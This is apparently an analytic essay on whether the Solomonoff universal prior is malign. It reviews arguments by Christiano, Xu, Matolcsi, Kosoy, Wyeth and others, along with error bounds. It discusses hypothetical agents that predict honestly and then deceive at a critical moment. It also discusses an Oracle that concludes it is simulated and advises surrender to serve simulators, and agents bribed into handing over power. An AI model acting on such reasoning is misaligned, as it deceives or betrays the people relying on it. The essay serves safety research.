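One objection is that a predictor that is right for the first N bits and then goes wrong must be more complicated than one that is right throughout, because it needs everything the accurate predictor needs plus an instruction to switch. The accurate predictor would then always have more weight.

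A program that contains an instruction to copy an accurate predictor and then switch to different predictions has less weight than the predictor itself, because it must also specify when to switch. If the switch comes at an arbitrary point in the first trillion bits, specifying that point takes about 40 bits, so the program has about a trillionth of the predictor's weight.

Xu replies that the malign hypotheses in Christiano's argument contain no such instruction. Their programs consist of laws, a starting state and an output channel. The agents appear when the program runs, and they decide for themselves to predict accurately until a false forecast would serve their goals. The same short program generates both the accurate forecasts and the false one, much as a short formula generates every digit of pi. Keeping these agents honest would require a different program, and there is no reason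 to expect it to be shorter.

The reply shows that the decision to deviate need not add to the program's length. But specifying the agents' universe and output channel still takes bits, and any improbability in the agents' behaviour adds more. For example, if only one in 32 of the civilisations that copy the data would deviate, the malign ones incur a penalty of another five bits. The objection therefore does not prove in general that malign hypotheses must lose. Whether they do depends on how their total in bits compares with that of competing hypotheses.

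### The anthropic update

Christiano's main reason for thinking the count favours the agents is an advantage he calls the anthropic update. A program that points directly at one camera has to distinguish it from every other place that data could come from. Agents who want influence can ignore nearly all of those places, including planets without life, civilisations that never think of universal prediction, and cameras whose data nobody uses for anything important. In one exchange Christiano supposes that one string in a quadrillion is important to influence, which would give the agents an advantage of about 50 bits.

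The agents can influence only people whose universal machine gives the agents' universe a short program, so they can also assume that the user has such a machine and look for the decisions that such people make.

Christiano has written this comparison as a product of probabilities. A program that finds the user by simulating our world and searching it for important forecasts has a weight proportional to

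P(our world) × P(important forecast | our world) × P(this machine | important forecast) × P(this user | this machine)

The agents sample worlds using the same prior as the user, but they consider only people who make important forecasts with this machine. Their chance of copying the right data is therefore proportional to

P(our world) × P(this user | this machine)

The two middle factors no longer apply, but the agents' hypothesis loses prior weight because it must specify their universe and output channel, and because the agents might not decide to do any of this.

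Agents cannot gain an advantage on all data in this way. Xu notes that no method of prediction beats the universal prior across every possible distribution over strings. The agents predict badly in worlds where nobody uses the universal prior for anything that matters, since they have nothing to gain there by predicting well.

The universal predictor cannot make the anthropic update itself, because its weights do not depend on who is using it or why. In *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument*, Cole Wyeth (2025) writes that Solomonoff induction does not expect to be running on a computer. He considers this unreasonable, since we know that anything that reasons about our universe is also part of it, and he thinks it might leave the predictor open to attack. He still has many reservations about the argument as a whole.

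### Why no rival can outscore the agents on average

Christiano adds a more mathematical argument about what happens as data accumulate. Let q be the distribution over the data streams that people feed to the universal predictor to make important decisions, with more weight on the more important ones. Suppose that the agents' hypothesis makes exactly the same forecasts as q. As in Hutter's proof of Pareto-optimality, no predictor has a lower expected log loss than q on data drawn from q.

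Suppose that the agents' hypothesis starts with a share w of the mixture p. After data x, its share is w × q(x)/p(x). Taking logarithms and averaging over data from q gives

expected log₂(share) = log₂ w + expected value of log₂(q(x)/p(x))

The last term is the relative entropy between q and p, which is never negative and never decreases as x gets longer. So as long as the agents keep forecasting with q, the logarithm of their share, averaged over all important uses, starts at log₂ w and never decreases.

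To illustrate the effect, suppose there are 1,024 cameras with distinct data, and data from eight of them is used to make important decisions. Direct hypotheses hold 99 percent of the weight, spread evenly over all the cameras. The agents' hypothesis holds the remaining 1 percent and copies data only from the eight important cameras, each with equal probability.

Once the data have identified one of the eight cameras, the direct hypothesis for it contributes 0.99/1,024, or about 0.00097, and the agents' hypothesis contributes 0.01/8, or 0.00125. The agents' share has risen from 1 percent to 56 percent. It would have fallen to zero if the data had come from any of the other 1,016 cameras, which nobody uses to make important decisions.

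This argument is sound, but it rests on the strong assumption that the agents know q, which means knowing what other civilisations do with their predictors. If they forecast with a poor estimate of q, they lose the relative entropy between q and the estimate. The result is also an average over important uses, so the agents may still predict some users' data badly.

Another hypothesis that forecast with q would predict as well as the agents do, so only their starting weights would separate the two. Christiano thinks a direct program for q would be much longer than the agents' program, because it would have to define the universal prior and what makes a decision important. Critics have counted the lengths differently. Christiano suggests that, once the data are at all interesting, the agents' starting weight could plausibly be more than one in a million or one in a billion, which he calls "absurdly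 high".

### Xu's estimates

Xu tried to put numbers on some of these quantities. They are guesses, and he presents them as guesses.

| Quantity | Xu's guess | In bits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rules of the Game of Life | 4 to 6 bytes | 32 to 48 |
| Starting pattern that leads to intelligent life | 8 bytes | 64 |
| Rule for reading off a cell | 2 bytes | 16 |
| All three together | about 16 bytes | about 128 |
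| Reasonable range for a universe with agents | 10 to 1,000 bytes | 80 to 8,000 |
| What the data reveal about the user's situation | at least a million bytes | at least 8 million |
| Agents' gain from the choice of machine | a factor of a million to a billion | 20 to 30 |
| Agents' gain from considering only important decisions | a factor of 1,000 | 10 |

To estimate the length of the rules, Xu looked at programs by hobbyists who compete to write the shortest code. Their versions of the Game of Life take 6, 32, 39 or 96 bytes, depending on the programming language. He uses the smallest figure because the agents can concentrate on users whose machine gives the agents' universe a short description, so the estimate holds only for those users. On a machine that needed 96 bytes for the rules, the same universe would take another 720 bits to describe.

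The figure for the starting pattern is the weakest. The smallest pattern known to grow forever in the Game of Life has 10 cells, and a variant called HighLife has a 12-cell pattern that copies itself. Xu guesses from these examples that some pattern in an 8-by-8 square would lead to intelligent life, though he notes that he is not an expert. Evolving intelligence takes much more than growing or copying, and he gives no evidence that so small a pattern would be enough.

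The million bytes cover everything in the data that shows somebody is using the universal prior, on a particular machine, for an important decision. Xu infers that any program that survives conditioning on such data is at least that long. Specifying a universe with agents would take at most 1,000 of those bytes, and the rest could specify further features that make its inhabitants care about this particular decision. Xu acknowledges that this estimate is somewhat circular.

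The agents' two gains total 30 to 40 bits, while guesses for the length of their universe's description differ by almost 8,000 bits. So the estimates cannot show that malign hypotheses outweigh the intended one, but they do make it plausible that the description of a universe with agents is very short compared with the data. Christiano points out that some of the uncertainty cancels, because the intended hypothesis must also specify a universe that can support life.

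### Agents who want different things

Many civilisations might try to influence the same forecast, and they have no reason to share a goal. If as many push one way as the other, their efforts should cancel out. Xu considers a further version of this objection, in which the agents foresee the cancellation and so never try.

He replies that the influence is unlikely to be evenly divided. Because a program's weight falls exponentially with its length, one simple universe may dominate any version of the prior. Civilisations with different values will also care about different decisions, so few of them may compete over any one decision.

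Even 100 equally influential universes with different aims could share the opportunity. Xu suggests each could act with a probability of 1 percent, which gives each a hundredth of the resources on average. If they chose independently, exactly one would act in about 37 percent of cases, none in another 37 percent, and two or more in the remaining 26 percent.

He thinks they would keep to such a scheme for the reasons behind functional decision theory, under which an agent chooses as if it were deciding for everyone who reasons the same way. They might also form coalitions through acausal trade, in which parties who cannot communicate keep to a bargain because each can predict what the other would do. This is the most speculative part of the reply, and the point about exponential weights does not depend on it.

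Christiano also answers that if few agents manipulated the universal prior, each would have a lot of influence, so more would find the attempt worthwhile. Competition would stop making it worthwhile only after manipulators held most of the weight. Even if their aims then cancelled perfectly, the forecast would be a compromise among the agents, and the user would have no reason to expect it to be true.

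### Which data streams are at risk

Little of this argument applies to ordinary data. In July 2018, Vladimir Mikulik restated it as the claim that, for some strings, a program that simulates a reasoner who decides to output the string is shorter than the intended hypothesis. Mikulik found it very plausible that such strings exist, but doubted that they include all or even most strings.

He considers a stream S whose opening people use to make a pivotal decision, and another stream S′ that begins the same way but continues differently. S′ should have a very low probability if no simple natural process produces it. But some reasoner may want people to expect S′. If the program that contains this reasoner is shorter than any natural description of S′, the program raises the probability of S′ above what it should be.

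Few openings would attract this kind of attention. A reasoner that searched many universes for pivotal decisions would end up with a short list, and choosing one item from it takes few bits. Other reasoners might prefer to promote S, the true continuation. Mikulik does not know which continuation would receive more probability. In either case, he argues, the probabilities after such an opening would mostly reflect what reasoners want people to believe.

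A critic in the discussion of Mikulik's post replied that if many people find it useful to predict S, there should be a simple reason why, and that reason should provide a short natural description of S. Christiano disagreed, writing that a camera a robot uses to make decisions is no simpler than any other place on Earth, "just more important". The agents' advantage depends on this difference, because they choose their targets by importance while the universal prior weights hypotheses only by simplicity.

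The most attractive target Xu mentions is a desperate civilisation that uses the universal prior to define the goals for its entire future. At the other extreme, where forecasts have no consequences, some agents might want to predict well for its own sake, and Xu is unsure whether their influence would be malign.

Mikulik's main remaining doubt is whether agents would have a motive to manipulate the universal prior. He suspects that hardly anyone would ever act on the true prior, and that agents who realised this would have little reason to spend resources manipulating it. Xu describes how this could arise if every civilisation concludes that the prior is malign and refuses to use it, leaving nobody with anything to gain by manipulating it. That would no longer hold if some civilisation failed to see the danger, or had so much computing power that it began to rely on a close approximation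 of the prior as soon as somebody there thought of the idea.

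## Would belief in simulators be a mistake?

The agents behind a malign hypothesis copy the user's data by simulating the user's world, so from the user's side they are simulators. Giving weight to their hypothesis means giving some probability to the claim that the user lives in a simulation whose owners may soon interfere with it. If that probability is reasonable, "attack" is an odd word for it, because the user has learned something surprising and possibly true.

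In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, Wyeth recalls his earlier intuition that the universal prior handles evidence properly, so if it gives weight to meddling simulators, everyone else should too. He also doubted that the weight would be large, because a hypothesis about a simulation of our world must also describe the simulators' world, and he saw no observation that this extra description helped to explain. He compared the simulators to God, whose existence seemed to him either to explain anything or, in more definite versions, to predict things that keep failing to happen.

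### An honest oracle

David Matolcsi's *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument* (2024) presents a version of the argument that barely uses Solomonoff induction. In his scenario, humanity has built a superintelligent Oracle that always gives its honest best prediction of what people will observe. During a territorial dispute with neighbouring aliens, humanity asks the Oracle how likely the President is, ten years later, to approve of how humanity handled the crisis. It asks for one prediction if humanity goes to war and another if it gives in.

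By any normal calculation humanity would win the war, and the aliens' demands are unjust. But the Oracle also considers how little computation it would take to simulate only an Oracle and its observations at such a moment. If some civilisation does this, there could be millions of simulated moments like this one for every real one, so the Oracle concludes that it is probably in a simulation. One natural reason to run such simulations would be to influence real Oracles that reason this way. The Oracle then estimates that the aliens' values are more typical among civilisations than ours. Simulators with typical values would show it a satisfied President after a surrender and a dissatisfied one after a war, so it predicts that the President will approve of surrendering.

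Matolcsi thinks Christiano's argument is the same except for the method of counting. An infinite universe may contain infinitely many real Oracles and infinitely many simulated ones, in which case the ratio between them is undefined unless each moment has a weight. The universal prior gives more weight to moments whose universe, and place within it, have shorter descriptions. Simulators in a large universe outweigh reality by running many simulations, while simulators in a simple universe might need only one, in a place that is easy to describe. Matolcsi finds this weighting strange. A friend who accepts it told him that creating the hottest object in the known universe must have benefited our souls, because it made our experiences easier to specify.

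The two ways of counting can also give different answers. Picking out one simulation from a trillion takes about 40 bits, so under the universal prior a trillion copies can together have about as much weight as a single one. Wyeth argues this in the discussion of his post, denying that a civilisation gains a factor of a trillion by running a trillion simulations.

Some of Matolcsi's readers objected that the Oracle is defective because it predicts well in simulations and terribly in the real world. He answered that it makes no elementary mistake, since most beings in its position are in simulations and it reports what it expects to see. I think both sides are right, by different standards. The Oracle may be well calibrated across all its copies, but its builders wanted forecasts that were accurate for them.

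Matolcsi also faced the objection that simulators with opposite goals would cancel out. He replies that a superintelligence could learn at least something about the distribution of simulators' values, and that a little is enough. He also suggests that simulators of every kind would favour handing power to an AI that works out what simulators want and serves them. He is much more confident in the basic claim that we are probably in a simulation than in these guesses about motives.

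*Malign Prior Arguments* also lists an August 2022 post by Charlie Steiner, who accepts that the prior is malign but says in his title that it is "not a big deal". Steiner had expected the prior to be harmless, because there seemed to be too many complicated worlds to manipulate and too few simple ones to manipulate them, but rough estimates of description lengths changed his mind. He still regards the result as mostly a curiosity, since nobody has an exact universal predictor, and predicting what the simulators would do without running their universe would be very hard. If he is right, it matters little in practice whether the exact predictor's credence would be correct.

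### The surprise of being a predictor

The reply is that the universal predictor would give simulators too much weight because it cannot make the anthropic update itself. Under its prior, Wyeth explains, the data might come from inside a star or from a random cloud of dust. The intended hypothesis therefore needs bits to specify that the sensor is on a robot, and a hypothesis in which simulators care only about decision-makers omits many of those bits.

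A person would not reason like this. Anyone who wonders where their observations come from already knows that they are thinking, so they don't need to explain why they are a thinker rather than, say, a cloud of dust.

In the earlier example of 1,024 cameras, data from one of the eight important ones raised the agents' share from 1 percent to 56 percent. If a reasoner instead assumes from the start that its data come from one of those eight, it spreads the direct hypotheses' 99 percent over eight cameras rather than 1,024. The direct hypothesis for the right camera then contributes 0.99/8, or about 0.124, against 0.00125 from the agents, so the agents' share stays at 1 percent. Their share rose in the earlier example only because the reasoner treated the camera's importance as a surprise.

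It is harder to say whether a reasoner is entitled to that assumption. If it starts with all 1,024 cameras and then learns that its own is important, ordinary Bayesian updating gives 56 percent, and the arithmetic is correct. The case for assuming that something is making predictions from the data seems strong to me, because no one would be asking the question if the camera had no predictor attached. The case for assuming that the predictions are important is weaker, because many predictors work on data that hardly matter to anyone. Finding oneself at a turning point in history may therefore be real evidence for simulators who are interested in turning points.

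*Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* argues that simulators would be a problem even for a better predictor, a "naturalized" one that expects to be part of the world. Aliens could guess the opening of the data that humans will feed to their predictor. They could then build many naturalized predictors and feed them this opening, followed by bits that would let the aliens take over the humans' system. If the aliens guess well, most of the naturalized predictors that see this opening will be theirs. A predictor that considers itself equally likely to be any of these will probably predict the aliens' bits.

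Finding a way to tell simulations from real places would not help, because the aliens could use real planets, which the post calls zoos. They could deploy tiny robots there to influence the person whose words the predictor is forecasting.

I think this settles part of the disagreement. Some of the universal predictor's weight on simulators would come from its failure to expect a predictor in the world, and repeating that failure would be a mistake. But Matolcsi's argument does not depend on it. If enough copies of a reasoner exist and most of them are in simulations, a reasoner that knows it is part of the world has the same reason to be suspicious as the Oracle.

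### The Holy One

Xu's article gives the impression that the problem comes from the universal prior's strange notion of simplicity. The AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy disagreed in a review, and used an allegory to explain why she expects the problem in any sufficiently powerful AI of a certain design.

You wake with no memories in a chalk circle. Seven wizards tell you that you are the Holy One, a being of godlike intelligence whom they have summoned to save their world from monsters. You badly want to help whoever summoned you. You soon understand the world's laws better than its scholars do, and saving it looks easy. But you cannot explain why you are the Holy One and not a milkmaid, or a clump of water in the sea.

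To find out, you study which simple universes produce intelligent life and what their civilisations tend to want. Kosoy calls this metacosmology. You discover that many would be inclined to simulate a world like this one from the Holy One's point of view, to make her conclude that she is in a simulation. The theory explains very well why you are you, though it explains nothing about the laws of the wizards' world. You decide that the simulators are your real summoners and set out to satisfy them. In an alternative ending, you use what you know of their desires to predict how they will alter the simulation.

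Kosoy draws three conditions from the story. The reasoner must prefer simple explanations, its hypotheses must be about its own observations and actions, and it must be able to work out metacosmology. She thinks every powerful agent will meet the first condition. Counting on an AI to fail the third is dangerous, because a more capable one might meet it. That leaves the second, which she calls cartesianism after René Descartes, who held that the mind is separate from the physical world. She tries to remove this condition with her alternative, infra-Bayesian physicalism.

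In the discussion that followed, someone asked whether Kosoy would believe the simulators' story if she studied metacosmology long enough. If so, she seemed to be on their side, and if not, it was unclear why an equally intelligent AI would believe it. She answered that the argument depends on who is considering it. The Holy One has good reason to think that simulators would target her, but a milkmaid has much less. An AI and its user can therefore reach different conclusions even if both reason well.

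Matolcsi's story contains the same conflict. A farmer whose planet the Oracle has signed away protests that nobody would simulate a poor farmer in such detail just to influence an Oracle. The Oracle agrees that this would be a good argument if the farmer existed, but it expects a simulation that uses little compute to contain only itself and its observations. A credence can therefore be defensible for the predictor and still mislead the people who rely on it.

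The same critic could not imagine becoming more than 95 percent confident in any argument of this kind. Kosoy attributed this to our ignorance of metacosmology. She asked the critic to imagine that metacosmology explained the exact values of physical constants that no other theory could explain. Evidence like that should persuade anyone, but the Holy One has none, and her confidence rests entirely on her question about who she is.

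### Wyeth's change of mind

Wyeth first replied to Matolcsi that these anthropic considerations do not apply to us, to oracles or to Solomonoff induction. He wrote that the arguments were too informal and that intuition is a poor guide to description lengths. In April 2025 he said he had partly changed his mind after conversations at a conference, particularly with Sam Eisenstat, who explained the argument slightly differently.

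Wyeth had earlier objected that the simulators' hypothesis must also specify the user's planet, so it could only be longer than the direct one. He had not allowed for simulators who skip every place without a decision-maker. Which hypothesis is shorter now depends on whether describing the simulators' universe takes more bits than skipping those places saves. Wyeth is unsure, but he thinks it cannot take many more. Intelligent life fills the simulators' universe, so a program that already contains the laws of that universe needs few extra bits to specify intelligence, and specifying intelligence makes the user's planet easy to find.

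Wyeth compares the argument to a case for intelligent design, addressed to someone who thinks that minds are separate from matter. He shortens that case to "I think, therefore God exists." Its premise is that you were unlikely to be a thinking being, since you might have been a rock, so perhaps another thinking being created the universe because he takes a personal interest in you. You would then need to find out what he wants before he overturns the natural order to punish you.

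He used to assume that Solomonoff induction would reject this argument on grounds of simplicity. He now thinks it would give the argument more weight than we might, because its prior makes it surprising for a predictor to be running inside a robot. This suggests that the predictor's error lies in its prior, since a hypothesis that explains minds deserves some credit if the prior treats them as an unexplained coincidence.

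Wyeth still sees many obstacles for the simulators, beyond their need for a simple universe and a lot of computing power. Intelligent life probably has to evolve quite early there, since specifying a very late moment in that universe's history may take many bits. He credits this point to Abram Demski. The simulators also need a strong desire to influence other universes, which Wyeth suspects is a philosophical mistake. Rival groups may find it hard to reason about one another, and therefore to coordinate. The user's world has to be computable and preferably simple, and the user has to be able to reason about the simulators at all.

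Even if all of this holds, he expects the simulators to start with no great advantage and to lose weight as time passes without an intervention. He guesses that the universal prior "probably isn't malign" in practice, and he does not know whether the question has any practical importance. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025), from the same month, addresses a wider problem. It concerns AIXI, Hutter's ideal decision-maker based on the universal prior, and tries to prove the failures that people commonly attribute to AIXI when it is part of the world it acts in.

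### Believing in simulators without obeying them

Simulators gain from a belief only if somebody acts on it. In *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction*, Wei Dai asks whether an AI that approximated Solomonoff induction might do as well as any other agent we could build, even without what we would consider correct beliefs. If the prior is malign, the AI would need a way of making decisions that works despite its belief in simulators.

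Matolcsi thinks the humans' biggest mistake was to ask the Oracle for a probability. Suppose there are 1,000 simulated crises for each real one, but the real decision matters a million times as much as a simulated one, because large parts of a universe depend on it. The probability of being in a simulation would then be 99.9 percent. But weighted by importance, the real crisis counts for 1,000,000 and the simulated ones together count for 1,000, so humanity should decide almost as if the crisis were certainly real.

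He applies this to himself. He thinks there is a decent chance that he is in a short simulation and will see a message of thanks in the sky when he finishes writing. But he would not bet $100 that this will happen, because if he won, the simulation would soon end and the money would be worthless.

This seems right for someone who knows what matters and can work out the stakes in each case. A commenter on *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* similarly proposes that an agent that suspects it is one of many copies should behave as the copy on the real Earth if that copy has the most influence, and that the right values are enough to make it do so. But the commenter adds that if an AI learns its values by observing a person and predicting what that person will do, simulators who can corrupt its predictions can corrupt its values too. The post itself discusses building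 a measure of importance into the predictor, but pessimistically. If the measure overrated some region of space, aliens could make their zoo planets look important by giving them access to that region.

A commenter on *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* made a bolder proposal, that the user refuse to act on the simulators' interference. Simulators spend resources on copying a user's data only because they expect it to change what the user does. If the user would never act on their interference, they have no reason to begin, and the probability that the user is in one of their simulations falls to almost nothing. The commenter suspected that the malign prior is more a problem about decisions than about beliefs, and that it would mainly trouble agents with a poor decision theory.

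Another commenter replied that any decision theory needs a model of the situation, and that model comes from the prior. Malign hypotheses are not marked as malign, so the agent simply holds them as beliefs about the world, and a suspicion that some of its beliefs are meant to harm it is itself a belief. The commenter asked the proposer to forget about simulations and imagine an agent whose world model suddenly predicts disaster after most of the available actions, then asked what it would mean for that agent not to take the simulators into account.

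The proposer answered that if the agent's reasoning ignored the simulators, they would not have simulated it. This argument uses logical counterfactuals, which are suppositions about what would follow if the agent's reasoning came out differently. The proposer admitted that nobody has a formal theory of them, and the exchange ended without agreement.

I think the critic has the stronger argument about the universal predictor. A forecast that a vaccine will fail looks the same whether it comes from evidence about the vaccine or from simulators who want people to abandon it. A user who refuses to be manipulated still has to decide whether to believe the forecast, and a user who ignored every forecast that simulators might have influenced would have little use for a predictor. Refusal could still deter simulators if they can foresee it. Steiner is unsure, but leans towards thinking that people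 could choose their actions so that simulators have no incentive to manipulate them. But the simulators would have to know the policy of the particular user whose data they copy, and they might not bother to distinguish that user from others who act on the forecasts.

Belief in simulators could also leave an agent open to bribes. Suppose simulators promise large rewards to any copy of an agent that does what they want, and the agent's prior implies that 99.9 percent of its copies are in their simulations. One commenter pointed out that even causal decision theory, under which only an action's effects matter, then recommends obedience. Wyeth replied that the agent can correct its mistake when it notices that the reward has not arrived. He added that threats might stay credible for longer, because an agent that always obeys never finds out whether they are real. The commenter answered that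 the agent may notice too late if the simulators ask for something irreversible, such as handing over all power before the reward is due.

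## Does the error bound leave room for a well-timed false prediction?

The guarantee limits only the predictor's total error, while the objection concerns a single forecast, so both could be sound. A case with two hypotheses is enough to show that they are compatible.

### A false answer that costs 100 bits

Suppose the intended hypothesis is a 1,000-bit program that prints the data exactly, and a malign hypothesis takes only 900 bits. Whether malign hypotheses really are shorter is a separate question. The two hypotheses agree on every bit until step T, when the malign hypothesis predicts a 0 with certainty and the real bit is a 1.

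By step T the data have eliminated every hypothesis except the malign one and the intended one. Both have predicted perfectly, so they keep their starting weights of 2^−900 and 2^−1,000 respectively. The mixture therefore favours the false answer by 2^100 to 1 and gives the true one a probability of less than 1 in 10^30. When the 1 arrives, the mixture loses about 100 bits. The malign hypothesis drops to zero, which leaves all the remaining weight on the intended one, and every later forecast is right.

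The total loss stays within the bound. Just before T, the mixture had given the data a probability of about 2^−900, so it had lost about 900 bits in eliminating the other hypotheses. The false answer brings the total to 1,000 bits, the most that dominance allows for a source of this complexity.

If the malign hypothesis were 1,010 bits long instead, the mixture would give the false answer a probability of about 1 in 1,000 and lose almost nothing at T. The bound would still be 1,000 bits, because it depends only on the length of the intended hypothesis, while the outcome at T depends on the difference between the two lengths.

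That difference also limits how much harm can follow. On a deterministic source, the log loss still to come at any point is at most −log₂(w), where w is the intended hypothesis's share of the weight at that point. Just before T this bound is about 100 bits, down from 1,000 at the start. To calculate it, a user would have to know which hypothesis is the intended one.

The agents behind a malign hypothesis could also spread their 100 bits over several false forecasts. A false forecast made with certainty eliminates their hypothesis. If they instead give the true outcome a probability of 1 percent, they lose about 6.6 bits per false forecast and can mislead the user about 15 times before the intended hypothesis catches up. Hedging this way lets their hypothesis survive a false forecast, but it also makes the forecast less persuasive.

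### A limit on confident errors

The same accounting gives a general limit. On a deterministic source, the universal predictor's total log loss is at most K bits, where K is the complexity of the source. Each forecast that gives the truth a probability of ε or less adds at least log₂(1/ε) bits. So

number of forecasts that give the truth a probability of at most ε ≤ K / log₂(1/ε)

For a source of 1,000 bits and an ε of 2^−10, or about 1 in 1,000, the limit is 100. For a source of one megabyte, or 8 million bits, the limit is 800,000.

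| Probability given to the truth, at most | Errors allowed, 1,000-bit source | Errors allowed, one-megabyte source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1/2 | 1,000 | 8 million |
| 1/10 | 301 | 2.4 million |
| 1/100 | 150 | 1.2 million |
| 2^−10 | 100 | 800,000 |
| 2^−100 | 10 | 80,000 |

The limit also applies to answers longer than one bit, because the losses on an answer's bits add up to the loss on the whole answer. A page of misleading text counts as one error if the predictor gave the true page a probability of at most ε.

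These limits are strong if all forecasts matter equally. A predictor that answers a million questions about a 1,000-bit source and makes 100 confident errors is right 99.99 percent of the time, not counting less confident errors. But if ten of the questions are critical, all ten could be among the 100 errors. Someone who made one decision a day for 30 years would make about 11,000 decisions, and the limit for the one-megabyte source would not rule out a confident error on every one.

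The numbers in the table are upper limits, so the actual count could be much lower. Much of the loss on a real source might come early, from ordinary ignorance. A user also cannot calculate the best limit, because K is incomputable, as Leike points out in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016).

### Confident errors about a random source

The limit needs changing when the source is random, because an unlikely outcome is not enough to show that the forecast was wrong. A correct forecast for a fair lottery, for example, gives every ticket a tiny chance, including the one that wins.

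A confident error can instead mean that the predictor gives a probability of at most ε to a bit whose true probability is at least 1/2. The relative entropy between the truth and such a forecast is at least ½ log₂(1/(4ε(1 − ε))) bits, or about 4 bits when ε is 2^−10. The expected total over all predictions is at most K(μ) bits, so the expected number of confident errors is at most about 250 for a source whose K(μ) is 1,000 bits and 2 million for one whose K(μ) is one megabyte.

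This version is weaker in two ways. Each error uses up 4 bits of the bound instead of 10, because a source that gives the bit only an even chance supplies less evidence against the forecast. The limit also applies to the average over the sequences the source might produce, so a particular user could see more errors than the limit. Hutter's bound on Hellinger distances, which holds with high probability, helps with the second problem. For the 1,000-bit source, it implies that the chance of more than about 1,315 of these errors is less than 1 in 20,000.

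Leike also improves the earlier limit on wrong guesses, which allowed the universal predictor's extra mistakes to keep growing with the square root of the informed predictor's mistakes. That growth comes from bits that are close to a fair coin flip. If the true probability of a 1 always differs from 1/2 by at least δ, the expected number of extra wrong guesses is at most K(μ) ln 2 divided by δ, however long the sequence runs. For a source with K(μ) = 1,000 bits whose likelier bit always has a probability of at least 90 percent, the limit is about 1,730 extra wrong guesses.

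So even with randomness, malign hypotheses have limited opportunities to cause errors. The limits on the number of errors remain finite, but they don't restrict which forecasts are wrong.

### "Eventually never false"

A defender can correctly say that the universal predictor eventually stops giving confident false answers. On any computable deterministic source, it makes only finitely many confident errors, so there is a step after which its confident answers are never false. On a computable random source, its forecasts converge with probability 1, so the same is true of confident errors in the sense just defined.

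But the theorem does not limit how late a confident error can come, and no computable formula based on K could. For example, a program might print zeros while it carries out a long calculation, then print a 1 when the calculation finishes. After a long run of zeros, the universal predictor assigns high probability to another zero, so it makes a large error when the 1 appears. Among programs of a given length that do finish, the longest running time grows faster than any computable function of the length. The last confident error can come equally late, even though nobody in this example is trying to deceive the predictor.

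The agents in a malign hypothesis can also wait a very long time, because they choose when to deviate. A trillion correct forecasts rule out the malign hypotheses that would have deviated by then. The remaining ones made the same forecasts as the intended hypothesis, so the record does not change their odds relative to it.

The theorem also weights every error equally. Hutter's bound on total loss assumes a fixed maximum loss per decision. If the stakes of one decision are a million times those of an ordinary one, that maximum has to be a million times higher, and the bound rises accordingly. For a decision that puts everything at risk, the bound may be greater than everything the user has to lose.

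### Bushnaq and Gillen

The AI safety researchers Lucius Bushnaq and Jeremy Gillen argued about this question in 2025, in the discussion under Wyeth's post on the malign prior. *All of Lucius Bushnaq's Comments + Replies* contains Bushnaq's side. No argument he had seen against the universal prior convinced him, and he suggested considering a version that limits the length and running time of programs. Such a predictor would lose at most a fixed number of bits more than any efficient predictor in its mixture.

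Gillen answered that accuracy on past data was not enough, because the user also wants a predictor that generalises well, has no goals of its own, and does not make self-fulfilling forecasts. He asked how anyone would know that the predictor has these properties if the hypotheses are not even meant to describe reality. Bushnaq replied, "Because we have the prediction error bounds."

Gillen objected that the bounds he knew of could not exclude goal-directed programs. A program in the mixture might be a capable reasoner with a better prior than the mixture's. The mixture's predictions would then come to depend on that program, and if it had goals, it could wait any length of time before making a false forecast that served them. He said he might pay $400 for a post explaining how error bounds would rule this out.

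Bushnaq said he meant a limit on the total expected log loss over all the data. He added that real programs differ from the ones in the theorem because they can do more than output predictions, and might, for example, try to trick the hardware they run on. Gillen replied that he knew the bound, but that goal-directed programs also predict very well on average, so they "exist well below the bound" and can choose when to make false forecasts.

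Gillen had described the bounds as "asymptotic or average-case". "Asymptotic" is inaccurate for the bound Bushnaq had in mind, which applies after any number of observations and contains no unknown rate of convergence. *From SLT to AIT* proves a version for predictors that receive an input and forecast a label, such as whether a picture shows a cat. The proof makes no assumption about how the inputs arise, so the bound still holds if the kind of input suddenly changes. It therefore allows malign agents no additional error when the user moves from routine questions to a crisis.

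Gillen is right on the main point, however. The example with 900 and 1,000 bits satisfies Bushnaq's bound and still includes the event that Gillen feared. Ruling out that event would require a limit on how much shorter the malign hypothesis can be than the intended one, and the bound does not set such a limit. Bushnaq's position would be much stronger if the intended hypothesis were very simple. If it were 50 bits long, at most five forecasts could give the truth a probability of 2^−10 or less. But the intended hypothesis for a camera watching a busy part of the Earth is unlikely to be that simple.

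### When large errors can occur

The sum of the errors is not the only quantity that mathematicians can bound. Hutter also proves a limit for each individual forecast on a computable sequence. Up to a constant factor, the probability that the universal predictor gives to the wrong bit at step n is at most

2^(2K − K(n))

where K is the length of the shortest program for the sequence and K(n) is the complexity of the number n. A large error is therefore possible only at a step whose number has a fairly short description.

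The proof first bounds D(n), the universal prior's probability that the data follow the true sequence before step n and first depart from it at step n. Data can first depart at only one step, so the values of D(n) add up to at most one. Anyone with the program for the true sequence can also approximate D(n) from below. These values can therefore serve as weights in a code that describes n in about log₂(1/D(n)) bits, in addition to the K bits for the program. So K(n) is at most about K + log₂(1/D(n)), and D(n) is at most about 2^(K − K(n)). The forecast probability of a departure at step n is D(n) divided by the probability of the data so far. That divisor is at least 2^−K, so the forecast probability is at most about 2^(2K − K(n)).

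A worried user would want this kind of limit because it applies to the next forecast, but this one is loose. With a K of 1,000, it excludes no errors until K(n) exceeds 2,000. Writing down the digits of n takes about log₂ n bits, plus a few more to mark where they end, so every step in a stream of a trillion trillion bits has a complexity of roughly 100 bits or less, apart from a constant that depends on the machine. The limit starts to exclude errors only at steps whose numbers have about 600 digits.

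### Critical moments become rare

Wyeth uses the complexity of dates differently, to argue that a predictor should gradually assign less probability to interference by simulators. He was responding to Wei Dai, who had suggested that simulators could stop a simulation some time after intervening in it and use the computing power to start a new one from the user's real history, in which no intervention had occurred. Dai thought the combined weight of the simulations would then never decline relative to the real world, however many normal observations the user made.

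In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, Wyeth replies that a complete hypothesis about a simulation must also specify when the intervention happens. He combines the hypotheses with different dates into one, in which the user lives in a simulation with fixed physics and the intervention comes at an unknown moment. This combined hypothesis must divide a limited amount of probability among all possible moments, and it loses each moment's share when that moment passes without an intervention.

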